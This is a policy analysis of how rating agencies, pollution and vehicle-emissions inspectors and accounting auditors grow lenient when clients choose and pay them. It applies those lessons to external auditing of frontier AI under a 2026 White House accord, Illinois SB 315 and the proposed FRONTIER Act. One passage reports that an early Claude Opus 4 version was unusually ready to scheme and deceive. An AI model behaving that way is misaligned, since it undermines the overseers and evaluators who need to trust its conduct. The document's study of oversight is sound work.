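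By June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the CDO tranches from 2005–2007 that it had originally rated AAA, and 80% had fallen below investment grade, according to figures in the 2017 review. Catering to issuers can explain only part of this. The agencies also made poor assumptions about house prices and about how many borrowers would default at once, and lenders had granted mortgages carelessly. A single agency with no competitors could have made the same mistakes. Competition made things worse by giving each agency a reason to ignore the warnings its own model produced.

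The problem continued after the crisis. Flynn and Ghent (2017), in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied how a smaller agency, DBRS, competed with the three large ones in structured products. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, report that Flynn and Ghent found both the entrant and the established agencies loosened their standards to attract business. Vu and colleagues also mention a study by Morkoetter and co-authors in which competition made agencies put more effort into producing information about structured products but also raised concerns about rating inflation, which suggests that an agency can work harder while becoming more lenient.

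### When a new agency raised standards

Insurance companies also need ratings, because customers want to know that an insurer will be able to pay claims. A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurers until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), as described in the 2017 review, found that S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The insurers that went to S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best category. A strong insurer could use S&P's higher standard to distinguish itself from weaker insurers with the same A.M. Best rating.

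In this case the client sought out a stricter agency, which makes sense only if customers can recognize the strictness and the existing grade covers companies of very different quality. The finding is mainly about the standard the entrant chose. It shows that a new agency can win clients by being strict, but not that A.M. Best became stricter in response.

Xia (2014) found that an established agency's ratings can improve when it competes with an agency paid by investors. Egan-Jones was a small agency that charged investors instead of the companies it rated. After it began to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company became lower and followed market measures of risk more closely. Markets also reacted more strongly when S&P changed those ratings. A company could not escape a poor S&P rating by paying Egan-Jones for a better one, but investors could compare the two agencies' ratings, which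 made an inflated S&P rating easier to notice.

Vu and colleagues examined the government debt ratings of 132 countries from 2000 to 2016 and found that competition was associated with more lenient ratings in one case and stricter ratings in another. When Fitch's market share in a region was one standard deviation higher, ratings were about 1.6 steps higher at Moody's and one step higher at S&P. This pattern was stronger for governments that paid for their ratings. When DBRS gained market share, however, the three larger agencies became stricter. Vu and colleagues suggest that Moody's and S&P treated Fitch as a serious competitor for clients, while all three larger agencies found it more useful to undermine the credibility of the much smaller DBRS than to match its leniency.

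DBRS's own ratings were about 0.3 steps more generous than the others. For a time it was the only one of the four agencies to rate Portugal as investment grade, which kept Portuguese government bonds eligible for the European Central Bank's lending operations and bond-buying programme. Portugal did not default, so DBRS may well have been right. But when a rule accepts the most favourable rating available, the other agencies' strictness makes no difference.

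The effects on Moody's and S&P weakened after the United States and Europe began tightening regulation in 2010. The Fitch estimates are much larger than any Becker and Milbourn found for companies, and I think other regional changes may explain some of the difference.

### Who pays, and what else separates the cases

Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Around 1970, cheap photocopying let them share manuals instead, and the agencies began to charge issuers. S&P made the change for corporate bonds in 1974, a few years after Moody's. According to the 2017 review, Jiang and co-authors used this gap to test how the change affected ratings. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors, and rose to about the same level once it charged issuers. They rose most for weaker bonds and for large or frequent issuers.

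A later comparison by Strobl and Xia, covering 1999 to 2009, found that S&P was about a fifth of a step more generous than Egan-Jones to the companies most likely to bring S&P future business or to switch agencies. Investors did not seem to correct for this when pricing the bonds. Charging investors also has drawbacks, since those who already hold a bond may not want it downgraded. But of the factors that separate these cases, who pays has the most consistent evidence.

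Complexity matters partly because it determines who can check the agency's work. Anyone can compare a corporate rating with the company's published accounts, and Moody's and S&P could rate a company that refused to cooperate. But a CDO's issuer could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the data. AI certification could resemble either market, because an outside evaluator can test a voice agent that is already on sale but needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or its internal safeguards.

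Thousands of companies issue corporate bonds, whereas a few investment banks arranged most structured products and returned to the agencies repeatedly. An agency that refused one deal could lose many later ones from the same bank. However, Covitz and Harrison examined about 2,000 rating changes from 1997 to 2002 and found no sign that Moody's and S&P delayed downgrades to please large bond issuers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are few and likely to need repeated assessments, so they resemble the investment banks more than the bond issuers.

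The last difference is how soon errors become visible. A company may get its first rating ten or twenty years before its bond falls due, and an inaccurate rating can look fine for most of that time. In South Korea in 2026, the rating of JR Global REIT, a property fund, fell from A− to D overnight, Edaily reported. Two Korean agencies had also left defaults out of their downgrade statistics, although they disclosed the defaults separately, so even someone tracking the agencies' record could have missed the problem.

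Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose forecasts improved with competition, according to another study. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, and a forecast of next quarter's earnings is soon proved right or wrong. AI certifiers may get feedback quickly or slowly. A bank will soon notice a voice agent that invents answers, but the victim of a cloned voice may never find out which company's software made the call, let alone who certified it.

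## What auditors and inspectors did when clients chose and paid them

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is probably the strongest evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay the people who check them. It involved smoke from factory chimneys, which is much easier to check than a credit rating because a second person can measure it again the following week, as the researchers did.

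### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each factory hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors that filed inaccurate reports.

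Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. The regulator considered them useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

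Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 of these for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
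- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which factories they would cover.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

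The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges repeated readings at some of these factories too, which showed how accurate the old system was.

The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. For airborne particles, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of factories as below the limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, only 41% were below the limit and 19% were in that band. If the auditors' readings were bunched below the limit because factories spent just enough on filters to comply, the back-checks would have been bunched there too.

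The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had made clean factories look dirtier than they were. They had no reason to do this deliberately, but they may have written down plausible numbers because that was cheaper than measuring.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings met the legal limit, while the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

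About six months after the last audit visits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the other factories, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories and falls to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

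Honest auditing hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions in pollution. They probably did so because the regulator was much more likely to act on reports of severe pollution. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

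### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part contributed. They argue that each part would have been weak on its own. An auditor that received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because factories would still hire them. An auditor assigned at random would still have skipped the measurements if the fee did not cover their cost.

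These arguments fit the refusal formula. Under the old system, an auditor that reported honestly could expect the factory to hire someone else next time, so *s* was high, and hardly anyone checked the reports, so *d* was low. With assignment and fixed pay, auditors no longer lost business by reporting honestly, and back-checks made dishonesty riskier. Because the experiment changed *s* and *d* at the same time, it can't show whether changing only one would have been enough.

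Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to it, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the new system. Extra income alone doesn't explain it either, because a firm with more money could have done better work at all its factories.

The evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling as factories cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. The researchers did not randomize when the bonuses started, so something else might have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at factories outside the new system, where the auditors had not expected one.

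Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people who checked them. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by 3ie, which funded the study.

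### More garages on the same street

The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors, but it did not test how many auditors should compete. Vehicle emissions testing in New York State provides better evidence on that. The state licenses private garages to test cars, and *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

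New York fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage makes much more from servicing and repairs, which can cost the owner of an ageing Jeep over $2,000 a year. About half of that is gross margin. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The client's business, *F* in the refusal formula, was therefore worth far more to the garage than the test fee.

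Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in most versions of the analysis. That increase is small, but only 7% of cars failed, and Bennett and colleagues calculate that one more competitor led to a pass for about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and additional competitors had an effect up to about the fifth or sixth. The refusal formula gives a similar pattern, because each extra rival adds less than the one before to the chance that the client finds a lenient one.

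Bennett and colleagues tested whether competition caused the leniency, since cars in crowded areas might be in better condition, or mechanics there might learn from their neighbours. They controlled for each car's model, age, mileage and area, and made several comparisons. Garages that served only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a power company, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.

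They also found that competition had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to fake. A mechanic can pass a faulty car by erasing the fault codes stored in its computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks. The rules let older cars take the test with two self-checks incomplete and newer cars with only one. Competition made garages more lenient with the cars on which this trick worked best. It made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

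For each nearby competitor, a garage in its first year increased its pass rate about four times as much as an established one did. Without competitors, new garages were slightly stricter than established ones. About 40% of new garages closed within a year, so they had little future business to protect and needed customers quickly. Langenbucher's prediction about new AI auditors follows the same reasoning, which is supported by evidence at least in the case of garages.

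Competition was still only a small part of the problem. Earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimate that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail pass fraudulently. A garage with no other garage within two blocks can still lose a customer to one a few miles away, or may just want to keep the customer happy. Enforcement was also limited. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits. These audits and customer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109.

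In other industries, competition seems to discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies did significantly worse in their product markets after misconduct only when they faced competitive pressure. Companies under such pressure also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Customers can punish a company for conduct they dislike, but a driver who wants to keep an old car on the road benefits from a false pass on an emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage.

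### Paying for an audit without choosing the auditor

Clothing, toy and electronics brands pay for inspections of their suppliers' factories to check for violations such as child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid wages. Sometimes the factory or its agent pays instead. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, uses this variation to study 16,795 audits that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

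Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations, and about 0.6 (8%) fewer when the factory or its agent paid. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself at different times, so permanent differences between good and bad factories do not explain the drop. The brand nearly always decided who paid, and the researchers found no sign in interviews that this decision depended on how well the factory behaved.

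The brands also nearly always decided which factories to audit, so a factory that paid for its audit would usually have had little chance to look for a more lenient auditor. This may be why the difference is fairly small. In Gujarat the factories chose and paid their auditors, and the auditors misreported on a huge scale. But the 8% and 80% figures are not comparable, because nobody went back to the supplier factories to count the violations the auditors had missed.

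Teams also found 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. A team's training and gender mix made as much difference as who paid. Each additional training course completed by the team's best-trained member went with about 0.14 more violations found, so about four courses would offset the effect of having the factory pay. Mixed-gender teams found nearly half a violation more than all-male teams.

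An audit firm that wanted to please its clients could become more lenient without telling anyone to lie, by sending less experienced staff or letting the same people return every year. Neither practice would look like misconduct in the records of a single audit.

### Enron and the value of one client

A company's profits depend on many judgments, such as what a long-term contract is worth, so a second auditor can't check them as easily as a second inspector can remeasure smoke from a chimney. This makes accounting failures harder to interpret.

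Enron, an American energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after revealing that it had overstated its profits. At a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the chairman said that more than 4,000 employees had lost their jobs and investors had lost $70 billion. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago* reported on a memo about a February 2001 meeting where Andersen executives discussed Enron's debts and whether to keep it as a client. Andersen called this a standard annual review. A primary reason for keeping Enron was the $100 million in fees that Andersen might earn, according to an internal e-mail described by CNN Money (2002). The executives also believed they could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015).

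Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later dismissed the idea that these fees had influenced the firm, since Andersen was a $10 billion organisation. This is the usual argument for trusting gatekeepers with many clients. But if refusing a client costs 1% of the firm's revenue and a disaster would cost all of it, keeping the client is profitable on average whenever the chance of disaster is below 1%. Executives who thought they could manage the risks might easily have believed the chance was that low. They were wrong, and Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with destroying Enron documents.

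The firm's interests also differed from those of the people handling the account. Losing Enron would have cost Andersen about 1% of its revenue, but it would have been a disaster for a partner whose career depended on Enron. The value of a firm's reputation may therefore do little to restrain the person who signs the report.

It is still hard to say how much of this was catering to the client, because Andersen may have been lenient with Enron, deceived by it, or both. Morrison, in an accounting journal, quotes Andersen's defence that a $172 million error in Enron's 2000 accounts was too small to fall within the scope of the audit because it was less than a third of 1% of Enron's assets. An Andersen auditor wrote in an internal memo that Enron executives had withheld important documents for four years.

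### Consulting fees and opinion shopping

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The accountants' association ACCA (2019) describes a related practice called low-balling, in which a firm charges less for an audit in the hope of selling more valuable consulting. Such an auditor is in much the same position as a garage that offers an $11 test and hopes for years of repair work.

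Research on whether consulting fees weaken audits is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to barely meet analysts' profit forecasts, a common sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Other researchers found that this result depended on how fees and profits were measured. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no relation between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might go out of business.

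Reynolds and Francis (2001) found that the big accounting firms were more cautious with clients that were large relative to the local office auditing them, and more likely to issue warnings about them. They compared clients with offices because an office can depend heavily on a client that hardly matters to the whole firm. The result is surprising, since that dependence could be expected to make auditors lenient. Reynolds and Francis thought the firms were protecting themselves against lawsuits and damage to their reputations, which are greater when a large client fails. This was the average pattern, and it doesn't rule out occasional failures like Enron.

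Opinion shopping is difficult to study because companies that change auditors are often in trouble. They frequently get bad reports from their new auditors, and some earlier researchers took this to mean that shopping doesn't work. Lennox (2000) used data on British companies to estimate what report each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. It found that the opposite decisions would have led to unfavourable reports more often, so the companies' choices seem to have helped them, including when they kept an accommodating auditor and a new one might have been stricter.

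Nobody can observe the reports that those companies did not receive, so the result depends on the accuracy of Lennox's prediction model. It still shows why counting changes of auditor is a poor way to measure opinion shopping, since a company that already has a lenient auditor has no reason to leave.

### A cheap auditor that kept its clients

BF Borgers, an accounting firm in Colorado, grew by auditing small companies cheaply. A Bloomberg Law columnist used its history to argue that audit firms compete too much on price, in *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024). According to *Trump Media’s accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate* (Beyoud, White and Iacone, 2024), BF Borgers more than doubled its clients between 2019 and 2021 without hiring more staff to handle them, and one person was responsible for 147 audits. By 2023 only seven audit firms in the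 United States had more publicly traded clients.

In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. It found that at least 75% of the filings containing the firm's work from January 2021 to June 2023 relied on audits or reviews that did not meet professional standards. Staff had copied paperwork from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban on auditing public companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

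The public had plenty of warning about BF Borgers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, had found deficiencies in every BF Borgers audit it examined in two successive inspections, compared with 40% of audits across the industry in 2022. Canada's audit regulator had stopped the firm from taking new clients there. Quartz reported in *Trump Media’s audit firm sees its business practices come under scrutiny* that a national peer review programme had expelled the firm for being "so seriously deficient in its performance", and the NZ Herald reported that Colorado had fined it $5,000.

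Many clients stayed anyway. Donald Trump's social media company, worth about $5 billion when Beyoud and colleagues wrote about it, kept BF Borgers after going public and described reports about the firm's record as partisan. The SEC's ban forced more than 170 public companies to find a new auditor.

BF Borgers does not seem to have lost much business because of public exposure. About 84% of its clients traded outside the main stock exchanges, and many of them may have wanted an audit mainly because the law required one. This resembles the "regulatory licence" view of credit ratings. Detection therefore had little effect until a regulator took the licence away.

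The SEC's findings contain no sign that these clients had asked for false accounts. Some may just have wanted a low price and got an auditor that skipped the work, as probably happened in Gujarat, where the usual fee was below the cost of taking the samples. When clients can't see or don't care about the quality of an audit, a firm that does the work properly will struggle to match the price of one that doesn't.

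### Where reputation and inspection helped

Clients are more likely to leave a discredited auditor when they need investors to believe their accounts. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) studied ChuoAoyama, a large Japanese audit firm whose partners were involved in an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of the firm's clients left as doubts about it grew. They appear to have thought that keeping a discredited auditor would make their own accounts less credible. Fear of being caught up in a lawsuit is an unlikely explanation, because investors in Japan rarely sue auditors.

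In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices, even in Gujarat, where the audit market worked badly. A few clients apparently wanted a credible report, but too few to keep auditors honest across the market.

Inspection can help when reputation isn't enough. Some countries would not let the PCAOB inspect auditors of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the American public-company market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB, and that these firms had tended to do poorer work than those that stayed.

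The BF Borgers case shows that inspectors can also find a problem years before anyone stops it. Their inspections still gave the public accurate information about the firm, which clients could have used if they had cared.

Auditors also turn clients away. ACCA wrote in 2019 that Britain's largest firms were reviewing their client lists, intending to drop those they considered high-risk. Dropping a risky client protects the auditor, but it may not protect the public if the client then goes to a firm like BF Borgers.

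### Four firms and their largest clients

Since Andersen's collapse, four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have audited most large companies. In 2024 they earned 98% of the audit fees paid by companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the FRC, the British audit regulator. All 29 companies in the index that changed auditor moved from one of the four to another. In the United States the four earned 69% of audit fees in the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026).

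A large company that dislikes its auditor's opinion therefore has at most three obvious alternatives, and fewer if one already does consulting work that would compromise its independence. This lowers *s* in the refusal formula. But it could also lower *R*, because companies with so few choices can't easily abandon a large auditor after a scandal.

Researchers have found evidence for both effects. Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) found that American companies later had to correct their accounts more often in cities where auditors faced more competition. But Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012) found that auditors in more concentrated markets were more tolerant of clients that adjusted their profits to meet forecasts.

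A study of 42 countries by Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) may partly reconcile these findings. It found better accounts where the four firms together had a larger share of the market, but worse accounts where one or two of them dominated the others. Large firms may do better work because they have more expertise and more to lose, but still become complacent when they have no serious rival. The studies also use different signs of poor auditing. Corrections to accounts are especially hard to interpret, since a good auditor may have uncovered an old mistake.

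The average audit fee for British listed companies rose from about £397,000 in 2017/18 to £694,000 in 2022/23. ICAEW's *Audit fees rise by 75% since 2017* (2024) reported that the causes included both weak competition and a push for better audits. Fees alone therefore don't show whether companies are paying more because audits are more careful, because they lack an alternative, or both.

### Why these failures came to light

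Researchers could catch auditors in Gujarat reporting false readings because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant and a second team could measure the same chimney or drain soon afterwards. About a third of the readings that auditors reported as legal were false, so even 20 repeat measurements would almost certainly have revealed a problem. Some AI certification could be checked in the same way, for example by having two evaluators put the same questions to a voice agent and compare how often it invents an answer.

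A claim that a frontier developer manages its risks adequately would probably be harder for a second auditor to check. There is no agreed measure of adequacy, so if the second auditor disagreed with the first, that would be weak evidence that the first had favored its client. Andersen could similarly argue that Enron's early errors were too small to matter.

Smaller distortions take many more cases to detect. By a simple calculation, detecting a 0.09-percentage-point difference in pass rates between two groups of garages would require more than 600,000 tests in each group. New York had 28 million tests. An AI certifier with 50 clients could become slightly more lenient every time a competitor opened, and nobody could tell from its pass rate.

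## AI auditors and evaluators

Frontier AI developers already let outsiders test their models, mostly by choice. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, relies on donations. It uses free access to developers' models but takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Assessment firms such as Schellman check a company's procedures rather than its models, and the company pays them.

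The developer decides how much an evaluator sees. Usually it offers a nearly finished model for a few weeks before release, through much the same interface that customers use, and doesn't share its training data or internal records. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the training. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

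An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose a client, because a developer that dislikes its findings can stop giving it access. Donors presumably support such an evaluator partly because it can test models before their public release.

A developer may keep using an evaluator that gives it bad news. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which was unusually ready to scheme and deceive. Anthropic changed the model, published Apollo's advice when it released the final version, and used Apollo again for later models. The refusal formula assumes that a client will respond this way when nobody else will approve its product, but Anthropic was free to ignore the advice or keep it secret.

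Auditors of frontier AI have very few potential clients. Six companies have signed the White House accord on frontier AI, and probably not many more than 20 developers worldwide, including those six, train models on a similar scale. If three auditors each had two of the signatories as clients, an auditor that lost one would lose half of its frontier business. By comparison, Enron provided about 1% of the revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

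### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an AI safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The developer monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also summarizes part of the deal as "police yourselves".

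The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

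A developer can keep this promise by hiring almost anyone. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with the accord even if one's audit was much less rigorous than the other's. A developer might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers could still mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

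Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business if accreditation became compulsory, but the objection doesn't depend on that interest. The accord doesn't stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a developer that ends its auditor's contract after an unfavorable draft report breaks no law.

### How much an audit can find

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit report can tell how thorough the audit was. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs an institute that promotes such audits. At the lowest level, AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a wider look at how the company manages risk. The highest level, AAL-4, requires continuous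 verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The two upper levels need further research before anyone can offer them, so even a scrupulous auditor today would have trouble catching a developer that deliberately hid a problem.

If customers and insurers asked for a specific audit level, a developer could no longer pass off a week of testing as a thorough audit. Price competition would also do less damage, because buyers could tell a cheap AAL-1 audit from an expensive AAL-2 one. But they could not tell from the level whether an auditor with all the access it needed had interpreted the evidence generously to please the developer.

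### What the laws require

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits beginning in 2028. Similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start left about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need.

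The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of check. One is a compliance audit that copies much of the Illinois wording. The other applies only to the largest developers, which would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body that assesses whether a developer manages its risks adequately.

The bill is still a long way from becoming law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith thinks the November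 elections could still bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

All three checks cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act verification by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500m in the previous year | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years |
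| Main question | Did the developer follow the Act's rules, including its own published safety framework? | Did the developer follow its own published safety framework? | Does the developer manage catastrophic risk adequately? |
| Who chooses the checker | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a list of licensed IVOs |
| Conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on results | Same as SB 315 | Commerce Department to write the rules |
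| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | Developer | Developer | Developer and Commerce Department together |
| Control over the checker | Must have relevant competence, but needs no licence | Same as SB 315 | Licence, which the Department must revoke after certain failures |
| Special immunity | None | None in the audit clause | Covers most claims over catastrophic harm |

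The conflict rules in SB 315 stop the most blatant abuses by barring a developer from hiring an auditor in which it owns shares or paying a bonus for a clean report. But the auditor still knows that the developer will choose again next year, and the Act lets the developer replace an auditor that finds too much. The Act also has no rule on how long an auditor may serve, does not define "financial interest", and does not expressly forbid the auditor from selling consulting to the developer.

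A developer could change auditors in the middle of an audit. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, and the Act does not require it to disclose that an earlier auditor left without finishing one. A rule requiring such disclosure would have a precedent in financial auditing, where companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors within days when they change auditors and disclose any recent disagreements.

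A compliance audit doesn't test whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Under SB 315, the developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so an auditor can honestly report full compliance with a weak framework. A developer that expects a bad audit could also loosen the framework beforehand, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Only the IVO would have to judge whether the precautions are good enough.

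An adverse audit finding does not by itself stop a model. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, which is at most 0.6% of revenue for any company the audit rule covers. Under the federal bill, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. These auditors would therefore act as gatekeepers mainly by influencing customers, insurers and governments through their reports.

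The federal bill would give government officials more information than Illinois's SB 315 does. Illinois officials receive the audit report with the developer's redactions, and even on request SB 315 gives them only a redacted version. The federal bill would entitle the Commerce Department to the full IVO report and the supporting materials. The IVO would send its report to the Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no chance to press for changes to a finished report before officials received it, though it could still press for changes to a draft.

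### The IVO's licence and its immunity

The bill's most unusual provision requires an IVO's licence to be revoked if models it verified lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer failed to make them. This gives an IVO that suspects a fault a self-protective reason to report it. Rating agencies before 2008 had no comparable reason to publish their doubts about a deal.

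The threat of revocation depends on somebody discovering the IVO's failure. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that for almost any frontier model, and an IVO facing revocation would surely say so. A disaster would be the clearest proof that the protection was inadequate. The Department could also back-check an IVO by ordering an extra assessment "to reproduce or validate" its findings, but it never has to, and it could ask the same IVO to do the work again.

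Revocation may also be hard to carry out. If two IVOs shared all the business, closing one would leave its clients with a single provider that might not have enough staff to take them on. Both IVOs would know that a department that foresaw this would hesitate to close either of them.

If the regulator hesitated to act against an IVO, injured people could do little themselves. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and the victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $2 billion in an AI-assisted cyberattack could not sue the IVO. The bill also sets daily fines for developers that break the verification rules but none for an IVO that misrepresents its findings.

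There is a case for some immunity. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. Immunity also does little to weaken a small IVO's incentive to be careful, since it could never pay damages on that scale. But the bill gives the same immunity to large accounting firms, where it weakens that incentive much more because they could pay substantial damages.

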